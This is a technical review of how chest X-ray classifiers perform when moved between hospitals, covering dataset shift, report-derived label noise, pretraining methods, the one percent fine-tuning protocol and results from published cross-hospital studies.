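# Moving chest X-ray models between hospitals with one percent of the labels: what fine-tuning fixes and what it leaves

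## Radiograph collections, pretraining and the one percent test

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a radiograph and returns a score for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Training one from scratch usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled images. Most hospitals archive every X-ray with the radiologist's written report, but few have labels that a program can train on. In *Label-Efficient Chest X-ray Diagnosis via Partial CLIP Adaptation*, Dalsania (2025) treats this as the normal situation in a hospital. Such a hospital can take a model trained at another institution and adjust it with the few labelled images it has. The institution whose images first trained the model is the source hospital, and the one that receives the model is the target hospital. Any difference between their two collections, whether in images, patients,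 disease rates or labels, is called dataset shift.

### Four public collections

Researchers study this kind of move with public data, using one hospital's collection as the source and another's as the target. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that most of the work uses four collections.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
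|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | about 67,000 |

The labels in all four collections come from the written reports, and rarely from a second reading of the images. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labels the Stanford collection with a rule-based program that reads the summary section of each report. The program finds every phrase that names one of 14 observations, classes each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per observation. An observation that the report never mentions stays blank. The program has to check for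 uncertainty before negation because phrases like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) contain the word "exclude", which elsewhere signals absence.

Uncertain labels are common in CheXpert. For consolidation, where fluid or pus fills the air spaces of the lung, they cover 12.78 percent of the training studies, almost twice the share of positives. Anyone who trains on the dataset has to decide how to handle them, and Irvin and colleagues showed that no single rule suited every finding. Counting them as positive gave the best score for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and the worst for consolidation, though the validation set had only 200 studies (234 images). Three radiologists labelled that set from the images, and later papers often use it as their test set.

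Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran the Stanford program and a second tool, NegBio, on the Boston reports and marked the labels on which the two disagreed. Their images come from patients admitted to the emergency department. At the NIH, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, searched the reports with two tools that recognise disease names, then removed negated and uncertain mentions using hand-written grammatical rules, so a possible pneumonia gets no pneumonia label. The collection began with eight diseases and later grew to 14, which is why it is also called ChestX-ray14. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, had physicians label 27 percent of the Spanish reports by hand and trained a recurrent neural network on those to label the rest. Their scheme has 174 findings,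 compared with the Stanford program's 14 observations.

All of these methods make mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the accompanying image is labeled positive for pneumonia.

### Three kinds of pretraining

Pretraining is the first, large round of training, before any of the target hospital's labels are used. It produces an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding.

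In supervised pretraining the encoder learns from labels. The network returns a probability for each finding, a loss function penalises probabilities far from the label, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Irvin and colleagues trained their Stanford model this way on all 14 observations at once. The labels need not be medical. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes ImageNet, a large set of labelled everyday photographs, as the dominant starting point for medical image models at the time.

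Image-only self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, so a hospital could run it on its whole archive. SimCLR, a common method, makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its brightness. It then trains the encoder to give the two copies similar embeddings and to keep copies of different images apart. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* (2026) applies a method from the same family to two hospitals at once, with half of each batch from the NIH and half from Stanford. Chest radiographs look much alike whatever the diagnosis, so an encoder may learn to tell patients apart by the shape of the ribcage and learn little about disease.

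Image-text pretraining matches each radiograph to its report. In ConVIRT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, an image encoder turns a randomly altered radiograph into a vector *v*, and a text encoder turns one randomly chosen sentence from the report into a vector *u*. Training proceeds in batches of *N* = 32 pairs, and for pair *i* the image-to-text loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i, u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i, u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

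Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and τ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the right sentence among the 32 in the batch. If the network assigns every sentence the same probability, 1/32, the loss is about 3.47. If it assigns the right sentence a probability near 1, the loss is close to zero. A second loss is calculated in the same way for matching sentences to images, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 217,000 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR.

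CLIP, the best-known model of this type, applies a simplified version of the same idea to general images and captions. *GLoRIA* (2021) adds a second comparison, between single words of the report and regions of the image. None of these methods needs extracted labels, but the reports still provide supervision, because the sentences that the encoder learns to match contain the same diagnoses that the labelling programs extract.

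### Probing and fine-tuning

An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so someone has to attach a classifier and train it on local labels to get diagnoses. The method that takes the least compute is a linear probe, which keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its embeddings. ResNet-50, the usual encoder in this literature, produces an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so a probe for five findings has about 10,000 weights to train, while the encoder has more than 23 million. Full fine-tuning trains all of them. Zhang and colleagues did both, reasoning that a probe tests the quality of the features directly while full fine-tuning is closer to common practice. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) includes an intermediate option that trains only the last block of the network and the classifier.

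Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by training the new classifier alone for 200 steps before unfreezing the rest of the network. The classifier starts from random weights, so if the whole network trained from the start, the classifier's first errors would pass back into the encoder and disturb features that were already good.

Some papers describe linear probing as fine-tuning. *GLoRIA* uses "fine-tuned" in the caption of a results table, although the text describes a linear classifier on top of the pretrained encoder. Lan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Clustering-Guided Negative Sampling for Self-Supervised Joint Learning*, write of fine-tuning with one percent of the data but keep the encoder frozen. A linear probe can reweight the features in an embedding but cannot remove information from it. Probing is still the default in some recent work, such as *Does Vision-Language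 Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026), which uses it as the main classification test for encoders pretrained on MIMIC-CXR.

### AUC and shortcuts

Nearly all of these papers score their models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores above a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, a model might score two images with pneumonia at 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it at 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy image, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would not change it. Many papers multiply the figure by 100, and for CheXpert they usually average it over five findings (atelectasis,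 cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion).

A model can reach a high AUC by relying on a shortcut, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may not predict the label elsewhere. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on watermarks showing which hospital had seen the patient. Some hospitals treat sicker people than others, so the watermark did predict pneumonia in the training data. It still does on held-out images from the same hospitals, so the AUC there stays high, but it no longer does at a hospital with a different watermark or none.

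### The one percent protocol

The standard way to simulate a hospital with few labels is to hide most of the labels in a large collection. Under the one percent protocol, researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on a random one percent of the training set and test it on held-out images from the same collection.

The one percent test was already in use for ordinary photographs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which presented SimCLR, fine-tuned on 1 and 10 percent of the ImageNet labels. A ResNet-50 trained on one percent of the labels without pretraining classified 25.4 percent of the test photographs correctly, and the same network reached 48.3 percent with SimCLR pretraining. Later that year Zhang and colleagues used the test for image-text pretraining on radiographs. They reported results for 1 percent, 10 percent and all of the training data,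 each averaged over five training runs. *GLoRIA* reported results for the same three fractions in 2021, as did Lan and colleagues in 2025.

The term "one percent test" covers two different experiments, however. In one, the encoder pretrains on a hospital's images and is then fine-tuned on one percent of that hospital's labels. *GLoRIA* does this by pretraining on CheXpert and fine-tuning on one percent of its labels. This measures how much labelling a hospital could save by pretraining on its own archive. It doesn't test transfer between hospitals, because pretraining has already exposed the encoder to that hospital's scanners, patients and reports.

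The other experiment uses an encoder pretrained at one hospital and one percent of the labels from another. Zhang and colleagues pretrained in Boston and fine-tuned on Stanford's labels, and Palepu and Beam did the same with a random one percent of CheXpert. Only this experiment tests transfer between hospitals. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction among its test sets, using held-out MIMIC-CXR images as a same-hospital baseline for comparison with images from the NIH and Stanford.

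The two versions are easy to mix up, even within a single table. The main classification table in *GLoRIA* reports results on CheXpert, where the new model was pretrained, and on the RSNA pneumonia set, where it was not. The CheXpert scores for the rival method ConVIRT, 85.9, 86.8 and 87.3, are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published for an encoder pretrained in Boston. If *GLoRIA* took them from there, as seems likely, the comparison is between a model moved to a new hospital and one tested at the hospital where it was pretrained. Lan and colleagues avoided the problem by pretraining every rival method again on MIMIC-CXR.

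Collections with different names can also come from the same hospital. The RSNA set consists of NIH radiographs with new pneumonia annotations from experts. It is a fair external test for a model trained on data from Boston or Stanford. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* trains its classifier on NIH labels and then treats RSNA as a held-out hospital, even though both sets come from the same one.

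The number of images in one percent depends on the size of the collection. One percent of CheXpert is about 2,240 images, or 2,184 in the training split that Zhang and colleagues used. One percent of their RSNA split is about 250. They left out the one percent column for COVIDx, a collection of COVID-19 radiographs, where it would have meant about 136 images. Bustos and colleagues remark that many radiologists now read more than 100 X-ray studies a day, so labelling 2,240 images would take one radiologist roughly a month of ordinary reading, which is manageable for a large hospital but a lot to ask of a small one.

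The one percent count also leaves out the validation labels. Zhang and colleagues used a validation set of another 5,000 labelled CheXpert images, more than twice the 2,184 in the one percent sample, to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to test. A hospital with only 2,184 labelled images would have to make those choices with some of the images it needs for training.

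## How hospitals' collections differ and what happens to a model moved unchanged

To judge what fine-tuning adds, we need to know how well a model works at the target hospital without it. Models often do worse when moved unchanged to a new hospital. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a chest X-ray system developed for hospitals in Thailand, lists the usual causes as differences in imaging hardware, acquisition protocols, disease prevalence and labelling conventions. A hospital can correct for some of these differences without any labels, but others raise doubts about the labels themselves.

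### Images and labels as a joint distribution

Let *X* stand for a radiograph and *Y* for its label, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not. A hospital's collection is a sample from a joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*), which gives the probability of drawing a particular image together with a particular label. Dataset shift means that this distribution differs between the source and target hospitals. It factors in two ways:

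$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Here *P*(*Y*) is the prevalence of the finding, and *P*(*X*|*Y*) describes what images with and without it look like. *P*(*X*) is the mix of images regardless of label. A classifier estimates *P*(*Y*|*X*), the chance that a given image has the label.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a variable *Z* for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image *X* measures imperfectly. A new scanner then changes *P*(*X*|*Z*), and a new group of patients changes *P*(*Z*). In the formula above, both would appear as a change in *P*(*X*).

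A hospital with unlimited labelled images could train its own model and ignore the source hospital. So for each part of the shift, it is useful to ask how little information from the target hospital would correct it.

### Scanners and patients

At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers. The archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so air looked white. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report that their network learned to tell the two departments apart without error. They noticed the inverted colours only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

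The direction of the X-ray beam varies too. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the beam enters through the patient's back. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, the usual one for patients in bed, it enters through the chest and makes the heart look larger. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, report that PA views make up 61.6 percent of their NIH test set and 16.3 percent of the Stanford validation images. VinDr-CXR, a collection from two hospitals in Hanoi, has only PA views.

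Correcting differences in acquisition depends least on labels. A program can flip inverted images back, and Castro and colleagues list resampling to a common resolution and normalising intensity as standard steps, neither of which requires a diagnosis. Labelled images from the target hospital would also help by showing the model how each finding looks on the new equipment, but they cannot restore detail that the scanner did not record.

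Patients differ most visibly in age. In the subsets that Rafferty and Rajan used, 62.6 percent of the PadChest cases were over 65, compared with 11.9 percent of the NIH cases. If only the mix of patients changes, and a given image would get the same label at either hospital (*P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same), the old model remains valid, but only for kinds of patients the source images cover well. A DenseNet-161, a common convolutional network, trained on the NIH images reached an AUC of 0.938 for patients aged 40 to 64 but only 0.612 for those over 65. Labelled images from the target hospital could fill such a gap.

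The same diagnosis can also look different in different patients. Many NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show the chest tube used to treat it, while a patient arriving at an emergency department has the pneumothorax but no tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to detect tubes could miss the pneumothorax in such patients. When the disease itself takes a different form in the body, Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for the difference without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance changes. Labelled images from the target hospital would replace those assumptions with examples.

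### Prevalence

In the 2018 study, 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images had pneumonia labels, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of those from a hospital network in Indiana. If prevalence changes but images with and without pneumonia look the same as before, the AUC stays the same, because it does not depend on the proportion of images with pneumonia.

The share of alarms that are correct does change between hospitals, however. Zech and colleagues set the threshold of their NIH-trained model to catch 95 percent of the pneumonia cases in each test set. Its specificity, the share of images without pneumonia that it passed, was 0.247 at the NIH and 0.212 at Mount Sinai. But 1.5 percent of its alarms were correct at the NIH, compared with 40.1 percent at Mount Sinai.

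A change in prevalence alone is the easiest difference to correct, because the model can be recalibrated using only the target hospital's disease rate. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) treats recalibration as necessary after any such change.

### What the labels mean

Suppose a radiologist writes that a shadow may represent pneumonia. The text program at Mount Sinai counted a finding as present if the radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility, while the NIH rules discard uncertain mentions. The same image would therefore get a 1 at Mount Sinai and a 0 at the NIH, which is a change in *P*(*Y*|*X*). Some of the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals may also come from labelling rather than disease. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this kind of change, known as concept shift, the most severe form of dataset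 shift.

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue that differences in labels limit transfer more than differences in images do. They trained networks on each of the four large public collections and tested them on the others, for up to 18 findings. Cardiomegaly, edema and effusion transferred best. Infiltration, a vague term for a shadow in the lung, transferred worst, with inverted performance between PadChest and the NIH collection. Models from other hospitals detected pneumonia well on several collections but did badly against the NIH's pneumonia labels.

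They base part of their case on this unevenness. They argue that if only the images had changed, one would not expect more than half of the findings to transfer well while the rest varied so much. But a change in the images can also affect findings unequally, because lower resolution may hide a small nodule while leaving an enlarged heart visible.

Their comparison of old and new labels on the same NIH images is stronger evidence, with an F1 score of 10 percent for pneumonia. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and perfect agreement gives 100 percent. The score probably overstates the disagreement, because the new labels counted any lung opacity as pneumonia. For opacity, two separate relabellings of NIH images agreed at 73 percent.

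Labelling programs agree with each other much more closely. On the MIMIC-CXR reports, the two programs disagreed on at most 0.6 percent of the definite positive and negative labels for any finding. This rules out the quirks of either program as the main problem, but both label the same reports, so both would reproduce the radiologists' judgements.

Labels from the target hospital can teach a model the local convention. Cohen and colleagues think this is a reason not to fine-tune on local data, because the model would probably adapt to local biases that may not match what the image shows. But *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* favors local adaptation, citing an earlier study by the same authors in which it closed much of the gap for Thai patients.

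The two positions are compatible if the same labelling process produces both the fine-tuning labels and the test labels. A model that learns the quirks of that process will then score higher, whether or not it has become better at reading radiographs. Checking whether its reading has improved requires test labels from independent readers, such as the radiologists who labelled the small CheXpert validation set.

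### Three hospital systems in 2018

Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether a radiology network works on data from outside hospitals. They collected 158,323 radiographs: the whole NIH collection, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. Starting from ImageNet weights, they trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH images alone, on the Mount Sinai images alone and on both together. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

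| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse on images from the other hospital than on images from their own. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a drop in performance.

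The model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, well above its AUC at either hospital separately. The pooled set was easier because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 on the Indiana images is therefore weak evidence of how well the model reads radiographs. It scored higher on those images than either single-hospital model.

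A network can easily learn which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the source of 99.95 percent of the test images from NIH, 99.98 percent from Mount Sinai and 95.59 percent from Indiana. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

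To test whether a pneumonia model would use this information, they built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 percent, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9 percent and the NIH 0.1 percent, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures have wide margins of error, but the other three unbalanced cohorts also had higher pooled AUCs and lower Indiana AUCs than the balanced one. Because only the link between hospital and disease changed, this experiment is much better evidence of a shortcut than the ordinary comparisons between hospitals.

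### Four collections and seven architectures

Rafferty and Rajan ran a larger set of tests on the four public collections. They trained seven convolutional networks (ResNet50, ResNet101, ResNeXt101, DenseNet161, EfficientNetV2-S and two sizes of ConvNeXt) separately on each collection and tested every network on all four. To limit the differences between collections, they used only PA views and mapped the labels to six categories: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, lung cancer and pleural effusion. The table gives the lowest and highest of the seven networks' AUCs, each averaged over the six categories.

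| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.742–0.848 | 0.561–0.696 | 0.475–0.613 | 0.543–0.880 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.498–0.582 | 0.760–0.893 | 0.475–0.741 | 0.485–0.860 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.484–0.538 | 0.506–0.685 | 0.869–0.921 | 0.723–0.895 |
| PadChest | 0.533–0.646 | 0.480–0.681 | 0.806–0.830 | 0.923–0.944 |

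Large drops were most consistent when networks trained on PadChest were tested on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, where every network's AUC fell by between 0.26 and 0.46. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to whether a model's positive predictions are correct, fell by more than 0.5 each time. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR did little better than chance on CheXpert, even though the same program produced the labels in both collections.

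The seven NIH-trained networks of Rafferty and Rajan scored surprisingly low, between 0.484 and 0.538. Chapagai and colleagues also trained on NIH images and tested on Stanford's, but their two models reached AUCs of 0.824 and 0.803 over eight findings. They used radiologists' labels for the Stanford images, which would help, but label noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because an enlarged heart or a large effusion is easy to see at either hospital. A mismatch in how the images were scaled or processed might explain some of it. It would be unwise to treat near-chance performance as the normal result of moving a model.

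Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of collections matters more than the choice of network. Their conclusion fits the move from PadChest to ChestX-ray14, where all seven networks scored within 0.03 of each other, but not the move from MIMIC-CXR to PadChest, where ResNet101 scored 0.860 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.485. Because they used the same random seed throughout, we can't tell how much of such a difference comes from the architecture and how much from chance in training.

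Decision thresholds transferred even less well. Rafferty and Rajan chose each threshold using the source collection's validation images and kept it fixed. On MIMIC-CXR, the ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity (the share of cases it caught) of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001, so it flagged nearly everyone. Chapagai and colleagues saw the opposite error at Stanford. Their DenseNet-121's sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it missed almost every case, although its AUC for edema was still above 0.82.

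Rafferty and Rajan also trained a DenseNet-161 to identify which of the four collections an image came from. It was correct for every MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 image, 99.9 percent of those from PadChest and 89.7 percent of those from CheXpert. Guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. All the images were PA views, so view position cannot explain the result. The network may have used text markers, image processing or differences between patients. Its accuracy doesn't show that a disease classifier relies on the same features, or how much information about the source remains in a pretrained encoder's embeddings.

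To audit the labels, two board-certified radiologists reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 from each dataset for each of six categories. One radiologist agreed with 52 percent of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59 percent, and both agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia, their agreement was 45 and 40 percent on MIMIC-CXR, and 35 and 15 percent on CheXpert. For cardiomegaly, it was 80 and 95 percent on MIMIC-CXR, but 50 and 65 percent on CheXpert. These figures are rough because each category had only 20 images per dataset, but they suggest that the same program can label a finding more reliably at one hospital than at another.

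At least one of the radiologists disputed the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those cases the written report agreed with the radiologist's reading, which suggests errors in extracting labels from text. Some of the disagreement has other causes. The two radiologists disagreed with each other about the label on about a fifth of the images. Rafferty and Rajan had also renamed the program's "lung lesion" label as lung cancer, a narrower claim, which may have lowered agreement in that category. Because they took equal numbers of images from each category, the overall percentages do not estimate the error rate of the whole collections.

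### From adults to children

Children are an extreme case of a change in patients because their anatomy, diseases and the way those diseases appear on a radiograph all differ from adults'. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted eight pretrained models using 11,894 labelled adult images from VinDr-CXR and no children's images, then tested them on PediCXR, a collection of children's radiographs. They matched five labels across the two collections: no finding, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour and other diseases.

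Each model was adapted at three depths: a linear probe, fine-tuning of the last block, and full fine-tuning. The table gives the AUC on adults, then on children, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Pretraining data | Linear probe | Last block | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest radiographs | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.79 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.77 |
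| BiomedCLIP | Images and text from scientific papers | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday images | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.71 |
| CLIP | Everyday images and captions | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.69 |
| BioViL-T | Radiographs and reports | 0.81 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet labels | 0.78 / 0.56 | 0.81 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.66 |
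| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet labels | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.76 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.51 |

The two best models, RAD-DINO and MedCLIP, had AUCs of about 0.92 on adults and about 0.78 on children. The average model's AUC on children was much lower, at 0.61 after linear probing and 0.69 after full fine-tuning. A good score on adults was little indication of how well a model would do on children. With a linear probe, BioViL-T scored 0.81 on adults, close to DINOv2's 0.83, but only 0.39 on children, which is worse than chance.

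Deeper adaptation helped on average, but the effect depended on the model. BioViL-T gained 0.29 on children between the linear probe and full fine-tuning. RAD-DINO hardly changed, while MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP got slightly worse. DenseNet-121 improved by about 0.10 on both groups, so it became more useful for children but no more robust to the move. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 are unusually comparable because they share an architecture and size. RAD-DINO's large lead with a linear probe suggests that pretraining on radiographs helps, although the two models also differ in the amount of training data and the training method.

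The two test sets differ in more than patient age. In VinDr-CXR, Inácio and colleagues counted a disease as present if any of an image's annotators reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each PediCXR image. "Other diseases" covers different illnesses in children and adults. Some of the findings are also rare in children, and one unreliable AUC can greatly change an average of five. The benchmark therefore measures the combined effect of new patients, new images and new labelling.

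### Why a lower AUC does not prove a shortcut

A shortcut that stops working at the target hospital lowers the AUC there, but wrong test labels and harder cases lower it too. The effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. Let α be the share of images labelled positive that are really healthy, and β the share labelled negative that really have the finding. If the errors have nothing to do with how the images look, the measured AUC is

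$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a model's true AUC is 0.90, α = 0.30 and β = 0.02 would lower its measured AUC to about 0.77, even with no shortcut and no change in the images.

A model's AUC can also rise after a move if the new hospital's test labels are better. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their two NIH-trained models on images from Hanoi, the AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 for one and from 0.817 to 0.886 for the other, on the ten findings they could compare. They think cleaner labels are a likely reason, because a consensus of five radiologists labeled the Hanoi test images, while a text-processing program produced the NIH labels. The Hanoi images were also all PA views, which may have made them easier to read. A model could score higher for both reasons and still rely on a shortcut.

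Harder cases can lower a model's AUC even when the model isn't moved. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, worked entirely within MIMIC-CXR. They used discharge summaries from earlier admissions to estimate each patient's pre-X-ray probability of having a finding. Their image model had a lower AUC among patients at higher risk, and also when they paired each positive image with a negative image from a patient at similar risk. The model may have been inferring the patient's history from the image. Sick patients without the finding may also look more like sick patients with it, an explanation they could not rule out. The AUC could be lower at a target hospital with sicker patients for either reason.

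One way to separate the causes is to hold the images fixed and change only the labels. Let *R*ₛ(*x*) and *R*ₜ(*x*) be the model's expected loss on image *x* under the source and target hospitals' labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) averages both over a mix of images *S* that occurs at both hospitals:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_t(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{S}[R_s(X)]$$

This difference is the part of the change in loss that comes from *P*(*Y*|*X*), and the rest comes from the different mix of images. The calculation needs some labelled target data, though less than training a new model would. Applying it to raw radiographs is difficult because a network can easily tell two hospitals' images apart, so there may be almost no shared mix to average over. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a change in performance among several causes using Shapley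 values, which average each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added.

Testing a second model on the same outside images can also show whether a drop in score comes from the first model or from the images. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on images from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and the same months. The COVIDx model scored 1.00 on its own test set and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections, while the Henry Ford model scored 0.78 on its own test set and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same three. Hard cases or bad labels in the outside collections would have lowered both models' scores, so they cannot explain why only the COVIDx model's score fell sharply.

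To look for the shortcut itself, the same researchers took normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, altered the sharpness or contrast of half of them, and trained networks to pick out the altered ones. Although these networks had learned nothing about disease, they separated the COVID-19 images in COVIDx from the rest with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On the three outside collections, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

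## What fine-tuning on one percent of labels improves

A model that does worse at a new hospital can often recover after further training on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled images from that hospital. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested an encoder trained on Boston X-rays on Stanford's CheXpert dataset, and a linear probe did almost as well with one percent of the labels as with all of them. Between 2021 and 2023, other groups ran similar tests with more hospitals and more kinds of pretraining. The encoders in these studies are now old, but the studies varied the number of labels more systematically than most recent work.

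### From Stanford to Utah and New Zealand

*How to Train Your CheXDragon*, by Van Uden, Irvin and colleagues (2023), is the fullest of the early papers. They pretrained a DenseNet-121 on the 218,414 studies in their CheXpert training set, then moved it to Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The Intermountain images came from 5 emergency departments and 22 urgent care centres, and the Dunedin images form the public CANDID-PTX collection.

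Physicians had labelled both collections, so the test did not depend on a text-reading program. The Utah labels covered pneumonia, pneumonia with pleural effusion, and pneumonia in several parts of the lung. The New Zealand labels covered pneumothorax, acute rib fracture and chest tubes. One percent of the training data was about 190 studies in Utah and 154 in New Zealand, fewer than the 2,240 images in one percent of CheXpert. Random samples of these sizes would include about 125 Utah studies with pneumonia but two or three New Zealand studies with a rib fracture.

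The main comparison was between three encoders: one pretrained on ImageNet labels, one on CheXpert's 14 labels, and one on CheXpert images and reports using the *GLoRIA* method. For each encoder, Van Uden and colleagues trained a linear probe, either alone or followed by full fine-tuning, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The table gives the macro AUC, an average that weights every finding equally.

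| Pretraining | Adaptation | 1% of labels | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | Probe | 0.548 | 0.709 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet labels | Probe, then fine-tuning | 0.587 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| CheXpert labels | Probe | 0.812 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| CheXpert labels | Probe, then fine-tuning | 0.870 | 0.919 | 0.937 |
| CheXpert images and reports | Probe | 0.672 | 0.900 | 0.921 |
| CheXpert images and reports | Probe, then fine-tuning | 0.837 | 0.908 | 0.932 |

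The model pretrained on CheXpert labels reached an AUC of 0.870 with one percent of the target labels, about 85 percent of the way from chance to the 0.937 it reached with all of them. The ImageNet model scored only 0.587 with the same small samples, and 0.821 with ten times as many labels. So the small samples worked well mainly because the encoder had already learned from a large collection of chest radiographs.

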